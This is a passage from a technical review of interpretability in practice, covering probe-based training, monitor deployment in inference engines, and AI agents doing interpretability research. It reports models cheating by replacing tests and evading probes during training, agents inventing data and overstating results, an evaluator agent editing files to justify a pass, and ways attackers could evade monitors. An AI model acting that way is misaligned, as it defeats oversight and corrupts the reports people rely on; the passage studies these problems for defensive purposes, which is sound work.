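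For harmful answers, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a reward based entirely on a harmfulness direction. The table compares this method with DPO on pairs ranked by a language-model judge, and with an earlier method that adjusts the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score. The harm scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers did not use either set of prompts to choose which version of each model to report.

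| Method | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | General usefulness, relative to original | Original probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Training directly through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The reward from the frozen copy nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused a third of the safe prompts, which are worded to sound dangerous. A second model, an 8-billion-weight Llama whose refusals had been removed, did better, answering 81% of safe prompts. Much longer training turned answers into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. DPO and the reward therefore involve different trade-offs, and a developer whose users ask about chemistry or security might prefer DPO.

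In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks where it could cheat by replacing the tests, and ran each experiment ten times. With simple penalties from a probe or a language-model judge, the model still cheated in most runs. With the probe penalty, it also solved slightly fewer problems after training than before.

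The size of the penalty doesn't explain the failure. A pass earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5 and a flag deducted 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random, a cheat earns an average of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty earns more. Such simulated monitors did suppress cheating, even at 70% accuracy. But real monitors make systematic mistakes, and models can learn to evade them during training.

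Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitor flag more answers, adding easier problems, using a stronger judge, and discarding the answers that a probe flagged instead of penalising them. They tried these changes on two other tasks. In medical conversations where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the improved probe lowered such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, and the judge, which reads only text, lowered it by 23.2. In biography writing, where the model could earn points by inventing details, the judge lowered hallucination by 86.2 points and the probe by 9.

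### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety researchers call training against a monitor of a model's thoughts "the most forbidden technique", because a model penalised for bad thoughts may keep them in a form that the monitor no longer detects. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, applies this objection to Goodfire, which had just announced a programme to use interpretability to shape what models learn, described in *Intentional design*. Goodfire had also raised $150 million, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, so it has a commercial interest in whether the objection is right.

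Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody knows yet whether internal measures are worse than others. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because somebody is watching. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, which he expects to make a model hard to probe. He also thinks a penalty is more likely to work when the model has a good alternative to the penalised behaviour, because evading the penalty then only has to be harder than learning the alternative.

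A commenter on the post answered that the main issue is having a check that training hasn't touched. The commenter argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to inspect. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to work unless someone had already proved that it hid problems. Nanda countered that internals offer many checks, and that breaking one kind of probe might leave others intact. He also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to be much of a check.

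The critics' best-known evidence comes from written reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about cheating could leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing. Fel and colleagues found a similar problem with activations when training adjusted them through the probe itself. In the cheating task, the original probe's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 98% to 57%. In one longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

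Two results support careful use of probes in training. When the probe's score affected only the reward, the original probe kept 87 to 90% accuracy in the cheating task and an AUC of about 0.84 on harmful answers. A newly fitted linear probe could usually detect the property, even where the original had failed. Prasad and colleagues also found that their reward probes worked equally well for choosing corrections whether they used the trained model's activations or the original model's. Both studies come from Goodfire. Fel and colleagues' work also gives some support to Nanda's worry about refitting. In a tiny artificial network, frequent refitting left a property that no linear probe could read, though a small neural network still could.

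Nanda's later study with Wong and Engels is less reassuring. They applied ordinary penalties without adjusting activations through the probe, but the probe still became less reliable on the trained model. Discarding flagged answers avoided this, although the model still cheated in some runs. The results may differ from Goodfire's because of the tasks. Goodfire's model had an easy honest way to earn full marks, while Wong and colleagues' model solved only about a third of its problems when cheating took hold. That would fit Nanda's argument about good alternatives, but the studies also used different models, probes and lengths of training.

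Wong and colleagues' probes read the model being trained, so their result doesn't test probes on a frozen copy. Like Rakuten's sidecar, a frozen copy processes only the text that the trained model writes, so probes on it can't penalise an intention that never reaches the text. Using a frozen copy probably helps to preserve the trained model's own activations as a separate check, but it gives up the main reason for using internals in training, which was to reward a model for its actual reasons.

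The experiments also mainly tested whether probes could still find the property targeted in training, in models of at most 32 billion weights. The critics worry more about whether training against one fault, such as cheating on tests, makes other faults harder to find. An auditor could test this by planting an unrelated flaw in a model, training the model against a probe that detects cheating, and measuring whether a natural language autoencoder or a newly trained probe still finds the planted flaw.

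## Computing cost, access and upkeep

Researchers usually collect activations offline, with code that runs a few prompts at a time. A company that wants to run a probe on live traffic has to collect them from an inference engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. An auditor studying a very large model has to do the same, because research code would be too slow. The leading open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, are fast because they batch requests together, skip repeated work and split the model across processors, but these techniques make activations harder to collect.

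### Getting activations out of an inference engine

The basic tool is a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and that can copy or change the layer's output. A hook takes a few lines in ordinary research code, but in a serving engine it receives output from many users' requests at once. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) explains that SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests. Three prompts of 200, 50 and 700 tokens reach the hook as one table of 950 rows, and the hook's code must track which rows belong to which request. The rows also move as requests finish and others start.

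Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured what happens when this bookkeeping fails. They built a framework for vLLM that reads activations, applies an operator's rules and holds back the answer until the rules have run. In one test, they kept the probes and rules unchanged but stored each request's running scores by row number instead of by the request's own identifier, and stopped clearing the scores when a new request arrived. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. The system released 878 answers to HarmBench prompts that the correct version had refused, and the rule that checks every token raised no error.

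Engines also reuse earlier results when two prompts begin with the same text, as an agent's prompts do at every step, so they compute no new activations for the shared part. A probe meant to average over the whole prompt would then average over only the rest of it. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues read the activations at the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes.

Another shortcut is the CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of instructions that the graphics processor (GPU) replays without running any Python code. Python hooks don't run during a replay, so the engineer has to either turn off the recordings, which slows the model down, or build the copying step into them.

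Very large models need several GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. Goodfire copies the residual stream just after the GPUs have merged their partial results, which avoids reassembling it. The residual stream may be split even on one GPU. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models by editing NLA explanations, notes that vLLM stores it as two separate parts, so the method's hook has to edit their sum. A probe fitted on the full residual stream would return a meaningless score, still between 0 and 1, if it read only one part.

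### Why a live probe is cheap

In a model with 70 billion weights and 8,192 numbers in each activation, a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or roughly 16,400 operations. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, more than eight million times as many. Steering adds one vector, which takes about as many operations as a probe.

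*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a small second model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe does so little arithmetic that nearly all its overhead comes from getting access to the activation. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on models with 4 billion weights. The table shows the share of vLLM's normal throughput (text produced per second) that remained with each method.

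| Set-up | Throughput kept |
|---|---|
| Copying and scoring built into the CUDA graph; probes, or 15 features of an SAE or a similar dictionary | at least 96.4% |
| No monitor, but with the vLLM optimisations off that scoring on the main processor rules out | 81 to 85% |
| Python hook, with probes | 35 to 49% |
| 15 dictionary features, scored on the main processor | 17 to 22% |

The probe's computation per token stays nearly constant as models grow, so it takes up a smaller share of the total computation. On models with 8 to 32 billion weights, evaluating a set of rules at one point in each answer reduced throughput by 0.6 to 1.4%. But the framework doesn't support splitting a model across GPUs, so these figures don't cover the largest models.

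Copying activations out of the GPU slows a model more than scoring them there. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM while extracting one layer's activations for every token of a model with 30 billion weights. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 0.4 to 6.8% for its own tool, DMI-Lib, and 34 to 60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks that collected the same data. According to ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM's built-in extraction feature slows prompt processing by 20 to 42%. Nearly all of these figures come from developers testing their own tools, often against a competitor's. Even so, across these tests a careless hook could halve a service's capacity, while a careful one reduced it by a few percent.

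Throughput also doesn't measure how long a user waits to see text. The framework of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues holds the whole answer until the model has finished it, so that a refusal can replace everything. At 32 milliseconds per token, a 256-token answer would appear all at once after about 8 seconds. Evaluating the rules only once, after 64 tokens, would let the text start after about 2 seconds, but shorter answers would go unchecked, and a web agent's instruction to click a link may well be that short.

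The usual alternative to probes is a separate classifier that reads the answer, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3. HarmBench prompts still led to a harmful answer 3.3% of the time with Llama Guard and 1.7% with the probes. Llama Guard added 9.6% to the running time, and the probes added 3.7%. But the probes refused 3.1% of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, nearly three times Llama Guard's 1.1%.

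### Why stored activations, SAEs and NLAs are not

A probe can score an activation and discard it, but storing the activation takes 8,192 values of 2 bytes each, or about 16 KB, per token and layer. A billion tokens therefore take up 16 TB for one layer and about 1,300 TB for all the layers of an 80-layer model, while the text takes about 4 GB. A single million-token prompt needs 16 GB per layer, so a GPU with 80 GB of memory could hold one layer's activations for fewer than five such prompts. This memory demand made training on long prompts very expensive for Kramár and colleagues.

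To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified the inference engine SGLang and supplied existing text as input, because engines process input much faster than they generate output.

The forward pass copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory and continues while a separate thread moves the copies to ordinary memory. Another thread sorts the rows back into documents, labels each row with its position, compresses the rows and writes them to disk. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. The full run took ten machines six hours and produced about 33 TB of data after compression, or 11 KB per token.

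The computation takes 480 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and a terabyte of storage costs $20 a month, computing the activations costs $1,440 and storing them costs $660 a month, so storage becomes the larger expense after about two months. For most purposes it makes more sense to keep the text and recompute the activations when somebody needs them. At Goodfire's speed, one machine could reprocess a 100,000-token agent transcript in about seven seconds. To recompute activations, the operator has to keep the old version of the model. Any stored activations need as much protection as transcripts, because an NLA can recover much of the subject matter from them.

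Collecting too much also slows the model down, because activations leave the GPU over a link of limited speed. Yu and colleagues found that collecting at a small set of points slowed prompt processing by 13 to 32%, while collecting at all 325 points slowed it by 575 to 726%. DMI-Lib lets the operator choose between making the model wait and skipping collection for some requests. Skipping suits someone gathering research data, but if a safety monitor skips requests when traffic is heavy, an attacker could create heavy traffic to evade it.

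Training an SAE requires a harvest of this kind. Running one also takes more computation than running a probe, because each feature is in effect a separate probe. A dictionary 16 times as long as the activation has 131,072 features and requires about a billion multiplications per token. This adds only 1.5% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight model, but the encoder alone takes up 2 GB of GPU memory. A dictionary 128 times as long as the activation would add 12%, and its encoder would take up 17 GB.

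Someone who already knows which features matter can avoid most of this computation. The SAE rules that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested used 15 of 262,144 features, so their system computed only those 15. This works when each feature's value depends only on its own weights. It doesn't work for the web agent's SAE, which keeps only the strongest features, because finding the strongest requires computing them all. Searching for problems nobody has named also requires computing every feature.

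An NLA's written explanations take far more computation. At 400 tokens each, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating 400,000 tokens, 400 times the length of the answer. Explaining a sample of 50 tokens, as in the tests of evaluation awareness, still means generating 20 times the length of the answer. An NLA can instead be used in advance, as in *VERS*, where the running model needs only the steering vector that the NLA helped to produce.

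### Customers without activations

All of this assumes control of the engine that runs the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety concerns about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet most of its methods work only on models with public weights.

One way round this is to run an open model. Public tools have made that easier, even for the largest models. With vLLM-Lens, testing three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took about two minutes for Gemma 3 27B on two GPUs, and under four and a half minutes for the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on 16. The main obstacle is getting 16 such GPUs. Renting an open model from a hosting company doesn't solve the problem unless the host provides activations, and even vLLM's documented extraction feature saves them only for the prompt, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond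 Hidden States*. Prompt activations would be enough for a warning before the web agent acts, but not for the reading at the start of the selector, where probes and steering worked better.

People who use a popular open model may also find that the parts requiring the most computation have already been made. Neuronpedia (2026) offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, along with SAEs, probes and NLAs for particular models. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues wrote four rules each for a published SAE and a published transcoder (a similar dictionary that imitates a feed-forward layer), neither of which was trained for safety. Each rule covered a category of harm. Seven of the eight rules fired most often on their own category, but two of the SAE rules also fired on 9% of the safe prompts.

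Another way is to keep the closed model and run an open model alongside it that reads the same text, as Rakuten does. This needs memory for a second set of weights. In the tests in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-weight model with a probe used 6.5 to 7 GB of GPU memory, while adding a separate classifier model brought the total to between 8 and 22.8 GB.

The second model can judge only the situation that the text describes, but this can still be useful. Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probes support this, because they worked on recorded conversations, which is close to monitoring somebody else's agent.

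Customers without access to a model's internals have to trust the provider. Providers already run probes, but these target risks such as cyberattacks and don't help a shop whose agent orders the wrong part. In principle, a provider could let customers fit their own probes and return only the scores, which take up a few bytes per answer. However, attackers might use the scores to learn how to avoid the provider's monitors.

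### What a change breaks

A probe is a list of weights that applies only to one model's activations. A new model's activations may have a different length, and even if the length matches, there is no reason to expect the same position or direction to mean the same thing. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin for reading and steering activations. Its example configuration for detecting prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in an agent's input) lists 41 attention heads of one IBM model, so it is useful only to people running that model.

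| Change | Work for the engineer |
|---|---|
| A different model | Collect activations again, refit every probe, vector, SAE and NLA, and choose layers and thresholds afresh |
| Further training of the same model | Test the old probe on new activations, refit it if it has got worse, and reset the threshold |
| New prompt, page summary or tool list | Rerun the agent on test tasks, reset the threshold and consider fitting on several formats |
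| New engine version or settings | Compare the hook's activations with those from simple research code |

The third row still matters when the model hasn't changed, because reformatting the action list was enough to weaken steering on the web agent. The fourth matters because upgrading the engine can disable a monitor that hasn't itself changed. The framework of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues supports version 0.19 of vLLM with the older of two components for running the model, while Ko and colleagues' plugin needs the newer one.

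Refitting a linear probe for a new model takes little computation. Most of the effort goes into the data, and how much of it can be reused depends on what the probe detects. If the probe looks for harmful requests, the labelled requests are still valid, and the engineer only has to run them through the new model. If it looks for the model's own mistakes, the engineer needs new examples, because the old ones show the old model's mistakes. The probe therefore becomes harder to rebuild as the model improves and makes fewer mistakes. Aghzal and colleagues got about 675 invented actions from 2,071 steps, but a model that invented actions in 5% of its steps would need 13,500 steps to supply as many.

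Resetting the threshold requires its own data. At the same level of confidence, a 5% limit on false alarms takes 59 harmless tasks, a 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. A team can reuse the same tasks after each change, provided it didn't fit the probe on them, but it has to run the agent on all of them again.

### Sharing rules between models

Security teams have long shared rules for detecting attacks, through tools such as Snort for network traffic and YARA for malicious files. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) try to do the same for activations in *GAVEL*. They define 23 small elements of behaviour, such as "making a threat" or "payment tools", and combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Their phishing rule, for example, fires when the model is creating content and is directing someone to click a link or provide something, or is dealing with personal information.

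GAVEL shares its rules as text, along with a few hundred example sentences for each element, because two models' activations for the same sentence differ. YARA rules don't have this problem, since they can match the same bytes in a file on any computer. Each operator runs the examples through their own model, with a prompt that asks the model to think about the element while revising the sentence, and then trains a small neural network to recognise the elements in the resulting activations. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral 7B took per token. The same rules and examples worked on four models from different companies, the largest with 8 billion weights.

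GAVEL had an average AUC of 0.99 on nine kinds of misuse, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about the same subjects. A classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse had an AUC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. But GPT-4.1 wrote all of these conversations as well as the training examples. On ordinary conversations from two public collections, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other. At the higher rate, a service would get 88,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

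Some of the rules are also broad by design. The elections rule fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which would include a pupil's essay. An operator who adopts shared rules still has to set thresholds on its own traffic and read what the rules flag, although engineers can now see how others have done this. GAVEL is still a research project, according to *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, SC Media's article on its presentation at the 2026 Black Hat security conference.

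### What engineers want before they deploy

The LessWrong post *From "Understanding Neurons" to Production-Ready Interpretability* lists one practitioner's criteria for an interpretability method. The method should give repeatable results, run automatically, beat strong baselines, and fit into deployment, incident response and audits. A team should also be able to revalidate it after each model update. Orgad and colleagues' checklist for researchers overlaps with this list and adds that a method should work across settings and random seeds, and that an intervention shouldn't damage the model's other abilities.

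Probe rules can treat the same prompt differently when it is run twice. The numbers a GPU computes for one request depend slightly on which other requests share the batch, and a tiny difference can change a word and then the rest of the answer. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues submitted each prompt twice under normal settings, the rules treated the two copies differently in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs. All 5,964 pairs matched in a slower vLLM mode that removes this effect. An investigator who replays an alert under normal settings may therefore fail to reproduce it, even though nothing is wrong with the probe.

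The same framework does well on automation and auditing. It records the rule, score, threshold, token and version for every intervention, so a reviewer can see what triggered it. Because the rules on dictionary features depend only on the highest value each feature reaches, the operator can run the system once with its actions switched off and then work out what any combination of those rules would have done. These estimates matched the deployed rules' results to within a percentage point. When the researchers disabled the copying of activations after start-up, the system refused all 384 affected requests. Refusing is a reasonable default for a chatbot, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's data can do damage, so the operator has to choose the response before the first failure.

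The comparisons with other methods are the weaker part of the case. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GPT-4, when told what to look for, matched GAVEL on ordinary conversations. When they padded the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4 did much worse, catching only 12% of cases in its worst category, while GAVEL caught over 85% in every category. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might handle the padding better. Neither this study nor the one by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a text classifier fine-tuned on the same examples.

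Incident responders also need context for a score. A probe shows the person on call that something at token 212 crossed a threshold, but a model that reads the transcript can generate a possible explanation of what went wrong. Ko and colleagues' plugin includes a demonstration for agents that estimates, from the last token of the prompt, whether the next action will follow an injected instruction. To act on that warning, a responder would want the tool result containing the instruction, the agent's permissions and the action it was about to take. The harness already has all three, so the engineer should log them with the score.

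## Experiments in which AI agents do the analysis

The SAE in the web-agent study has 131,072 features. A specialist who spent five minutes on each would need more than five years of full-time work to label them all. Circuits take longer because someone has to design experiments for each component. Several groups have therefore given the work to AI agents, and some have tested whether anyone can detect the agents' mistakes.

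### Labelling a feature

A language model usually labels a feature in a single request, and nobody tests the label on new text. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that tests labels on new text.

One feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model had a label about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. To test a label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model, records how strongly each activates the feature, and compares the two groups:

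d = (average of the first group − average of the second) / standard deviation

The score d is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts that fit the label and on controls, divided by the standard deviation. Averages of 6 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 give a d of 2.5. For the original label, d was 0, so texts about troubleshooting activated the feature no more than the controls did. The agent first revised the label to colloquial French in discussions of technology, which raised d to 2.24, and its second revision reached 2.53. A label is too broad or wrong if texts that fit it leave the feature inactive, and it may be too narrow if the controls activate the feature.

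InterpAgent combines d with six other scores. For one of them, a language model reads the label and a shuffled set of texts and tries to pick out the texts that activate the feature. The system ranks the competing labels on each score and averages the ranks. The French labels had a better average rank than the original.

These scores are noisy. The third revision meant almost the same as the first, but its d was −0.72, meaning that its control texts activated the feature more than the texts it predicted would activate it. All four revisions kept the original label's reference to technology. Testing informal French about cooking would show whether that reference belongs in the label.

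Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They describe this as a consistent improvement, but the original label was up against as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores independent, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. With Claude, the original ranked first for 10 of 60 features and the four revisions for 10, 13, 13 and 14, close to an even split. The revisions resemble one another, so the rate expected by chance may be below 80% and the loop may help somewhat. A fairer test would compare the original with only the last revision, on texts written for neither label.

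Other checks are more encouraging. When the researchers steered the model with a feature the agent had labelled Spanish, the continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from someone named Michael in Iowa to someone named Carlos in Costa Rica. In a different model with very few connections, the system found two of four neurons that researchers had earlier identified by hand in about a day. The loop works less well for abstract features, and some features have no single meaning. In those cases InterpAgent reports all the labels that remain plausible.

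InterpAgent can also search for features that distinguish one group of prompts from another. It found 8,353 candidates for five language families, which a language model then screened down to 69. Someone still has to choose which groups to compare, so InterpAgent does not yet search for problems nobody has anticipated.

Refining one label takes 13 language model calls and costs about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini or an estimated $0.12 with GPT-5.4. At those rates, refining every label in the web agent's SAE would cost about $800 or $16,000. These prices are low enough for routine use, so label quality matters more than cost.

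### Explaining a circuit

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents a harder task with a more reliable answer key. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short, known programs. The programs show what each of the 163 components does, much as a planted flaw provided a known answer in the tests of Anthropic's NLA-equipped auditing agents.

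The agent gets five examples of the model's input and output and a list of the components that matter. It must assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the task of the whole circuit. In the researchers' system, HyVE, the agent observes each component, proposes a hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis by changing activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

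One program returns the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent found that the first feed-forward part gave very different outputs for "x" and other letters, and proposed that it detects "x". The agent confirmed this by replacing that part's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", which moved the result about 97% of the way to what a "c" would give.

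The next component is an attention head that averages this signal evenly over all the letters so far. For c, x, a, it averages 0, 1 and 0 to get the correct 1/3. One agent wrote that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions, but such a head would return something close to 1. One proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the fraction changed, but this could not show whether the head attends evenly or mainly to the "x" positions.

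The researchers scored the role names by checking them against the key. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers used the lower grade. These grades agreed well with those of human judges.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role name correct | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Description (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
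| Whole task correct | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because guessing from component names alone would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). Attention heads and feed-forward parts can be told apart by name, and in this benchmark attention heads have only two of the five roles while feed-forward parts have the other three. The 64% comes from always choosing the most common role for each kind.

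An agent can also work out the whole task without looking inside the model, because it sees the examples. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did but tested a cause in only 15 cases. In four cases, it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. HyVE did better on role names and descriptions.

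The three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came in later steps. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because it confused array shapes or misused the software library. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were less decisive. If no hypothesis survives three rounds, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which an engineer could easily mistake for a tested one.

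The researchers then tried HyVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model, that are involved in adding three numbers. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight components and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini, the best at identifying whole tasks in the benchmark, got only one right, because it often treated a strong logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered.

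Claude handled one head well. It first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but removing it did no harm. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and removing it together with two other heads lowered accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda had warned that this kind of redundancy could hide a component's role.

Running the whole benchmark cost between $34 with Gemini and $148 with Claude, or at most $1.76 per circuit. But HyVE starts from a list of the relevant components, which an engineer investigating a failed web agent would first have to find.

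### Remembered answers

Khan and colleagues left out the well-known Mary and John circuit because an agent might already have learned the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this was a real problem. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits from published research and used GPT-5 to check whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

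The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. It made about 14 tool calls per component, but did no better than a single request that gave Claude a fixed set of results. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the analysis, it had not said that it recognised the task, it had mostly used different terms from the original paper, and its answers had been imperfect, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect recall.

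To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent's performance fell sharply only when the noise level α was above 0.7. So the agent did use the evidence, but its resistance to moderate noise could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the results.

The published answers can also be wrong. One paper describes an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An agent that described the head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

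They propose a check that needs no published answer. An attention head has weights that determine where it looks and others that determine what it copies. The check swaps each set between two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. If two heads do the same job, the change should be small. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. Across five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groupings, from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's. The check can show whether heads belong together, but not whether the agent's description of them is right.

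### Convincing reports

Open-ended research has no answer key. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent that runs experiments in notebooks combining code and results. Given a model of DNA, an SAE and the genome of a bacterium, Scribe looked for interesting features and found one that Goodfire and its partners had already reported. Other tasks included steering an image model with the difference between smiling and frowning faces, and finding the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi.

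Goodfire gives no success rate, but it describes three kinds of error that make results look better than they are. Agents invented data when a bug blocked an experiment, presented weak results as meaningful, and accepted obviously faulty results, such as 100% accuracy, as breakthroughs. The company uses a second agent to criticise the first, and GPT-5 once found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code this way. People still have to check the results, which Goodfire says is increasingly the bottleneck.

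In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured how often such problems occur in 30 interpretability projects: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents and ten code repositories by human researchers. Their evaluation agent read each report, ran the code and tried to reproduce the results.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. In one replication of the Mary and John study, the agent reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the circuit scored −4.2%, where 100% would mean that it kept all of the model's preference for the right name. On average, it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published work. In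 another project, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

The headline rates are strict because an item counted as failed if it failed any of three evaluations. If the evaluator wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, the chance of wrongly failing it at least once in three independent runs would be 14%. Some failures were minor, such as missing packages. The human projects had problems too, including missing code and a broken notebook.

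The evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when it could not. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took under an hour, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. It also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

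### Editing another model's weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that an agent could repair a model by changing its weights directly, without training. The date comes from the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to repeat its reasoning until it reached the length limit. According to the Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra used Python to study the model's answers to practice problems. It traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

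| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MATH-500) solved | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Answers to those problems that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) solved | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Instruction-following score (IFEval) | 21% | 62.3% |

The repair was useful but did not make the model better at mathematics. Before the edit, the model finished about 7% of its answers and got 7.9% right, so it was probably already solving most of the problems it finished. Astra's attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom got stuck, produced no significant gain because ordinary arithmetic mistakes had no single local cause.

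*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic's finding that the gain on Qwen shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing tokens. An engineer should therefore try changing those settings first, which takes minutes instead of 20 hours.

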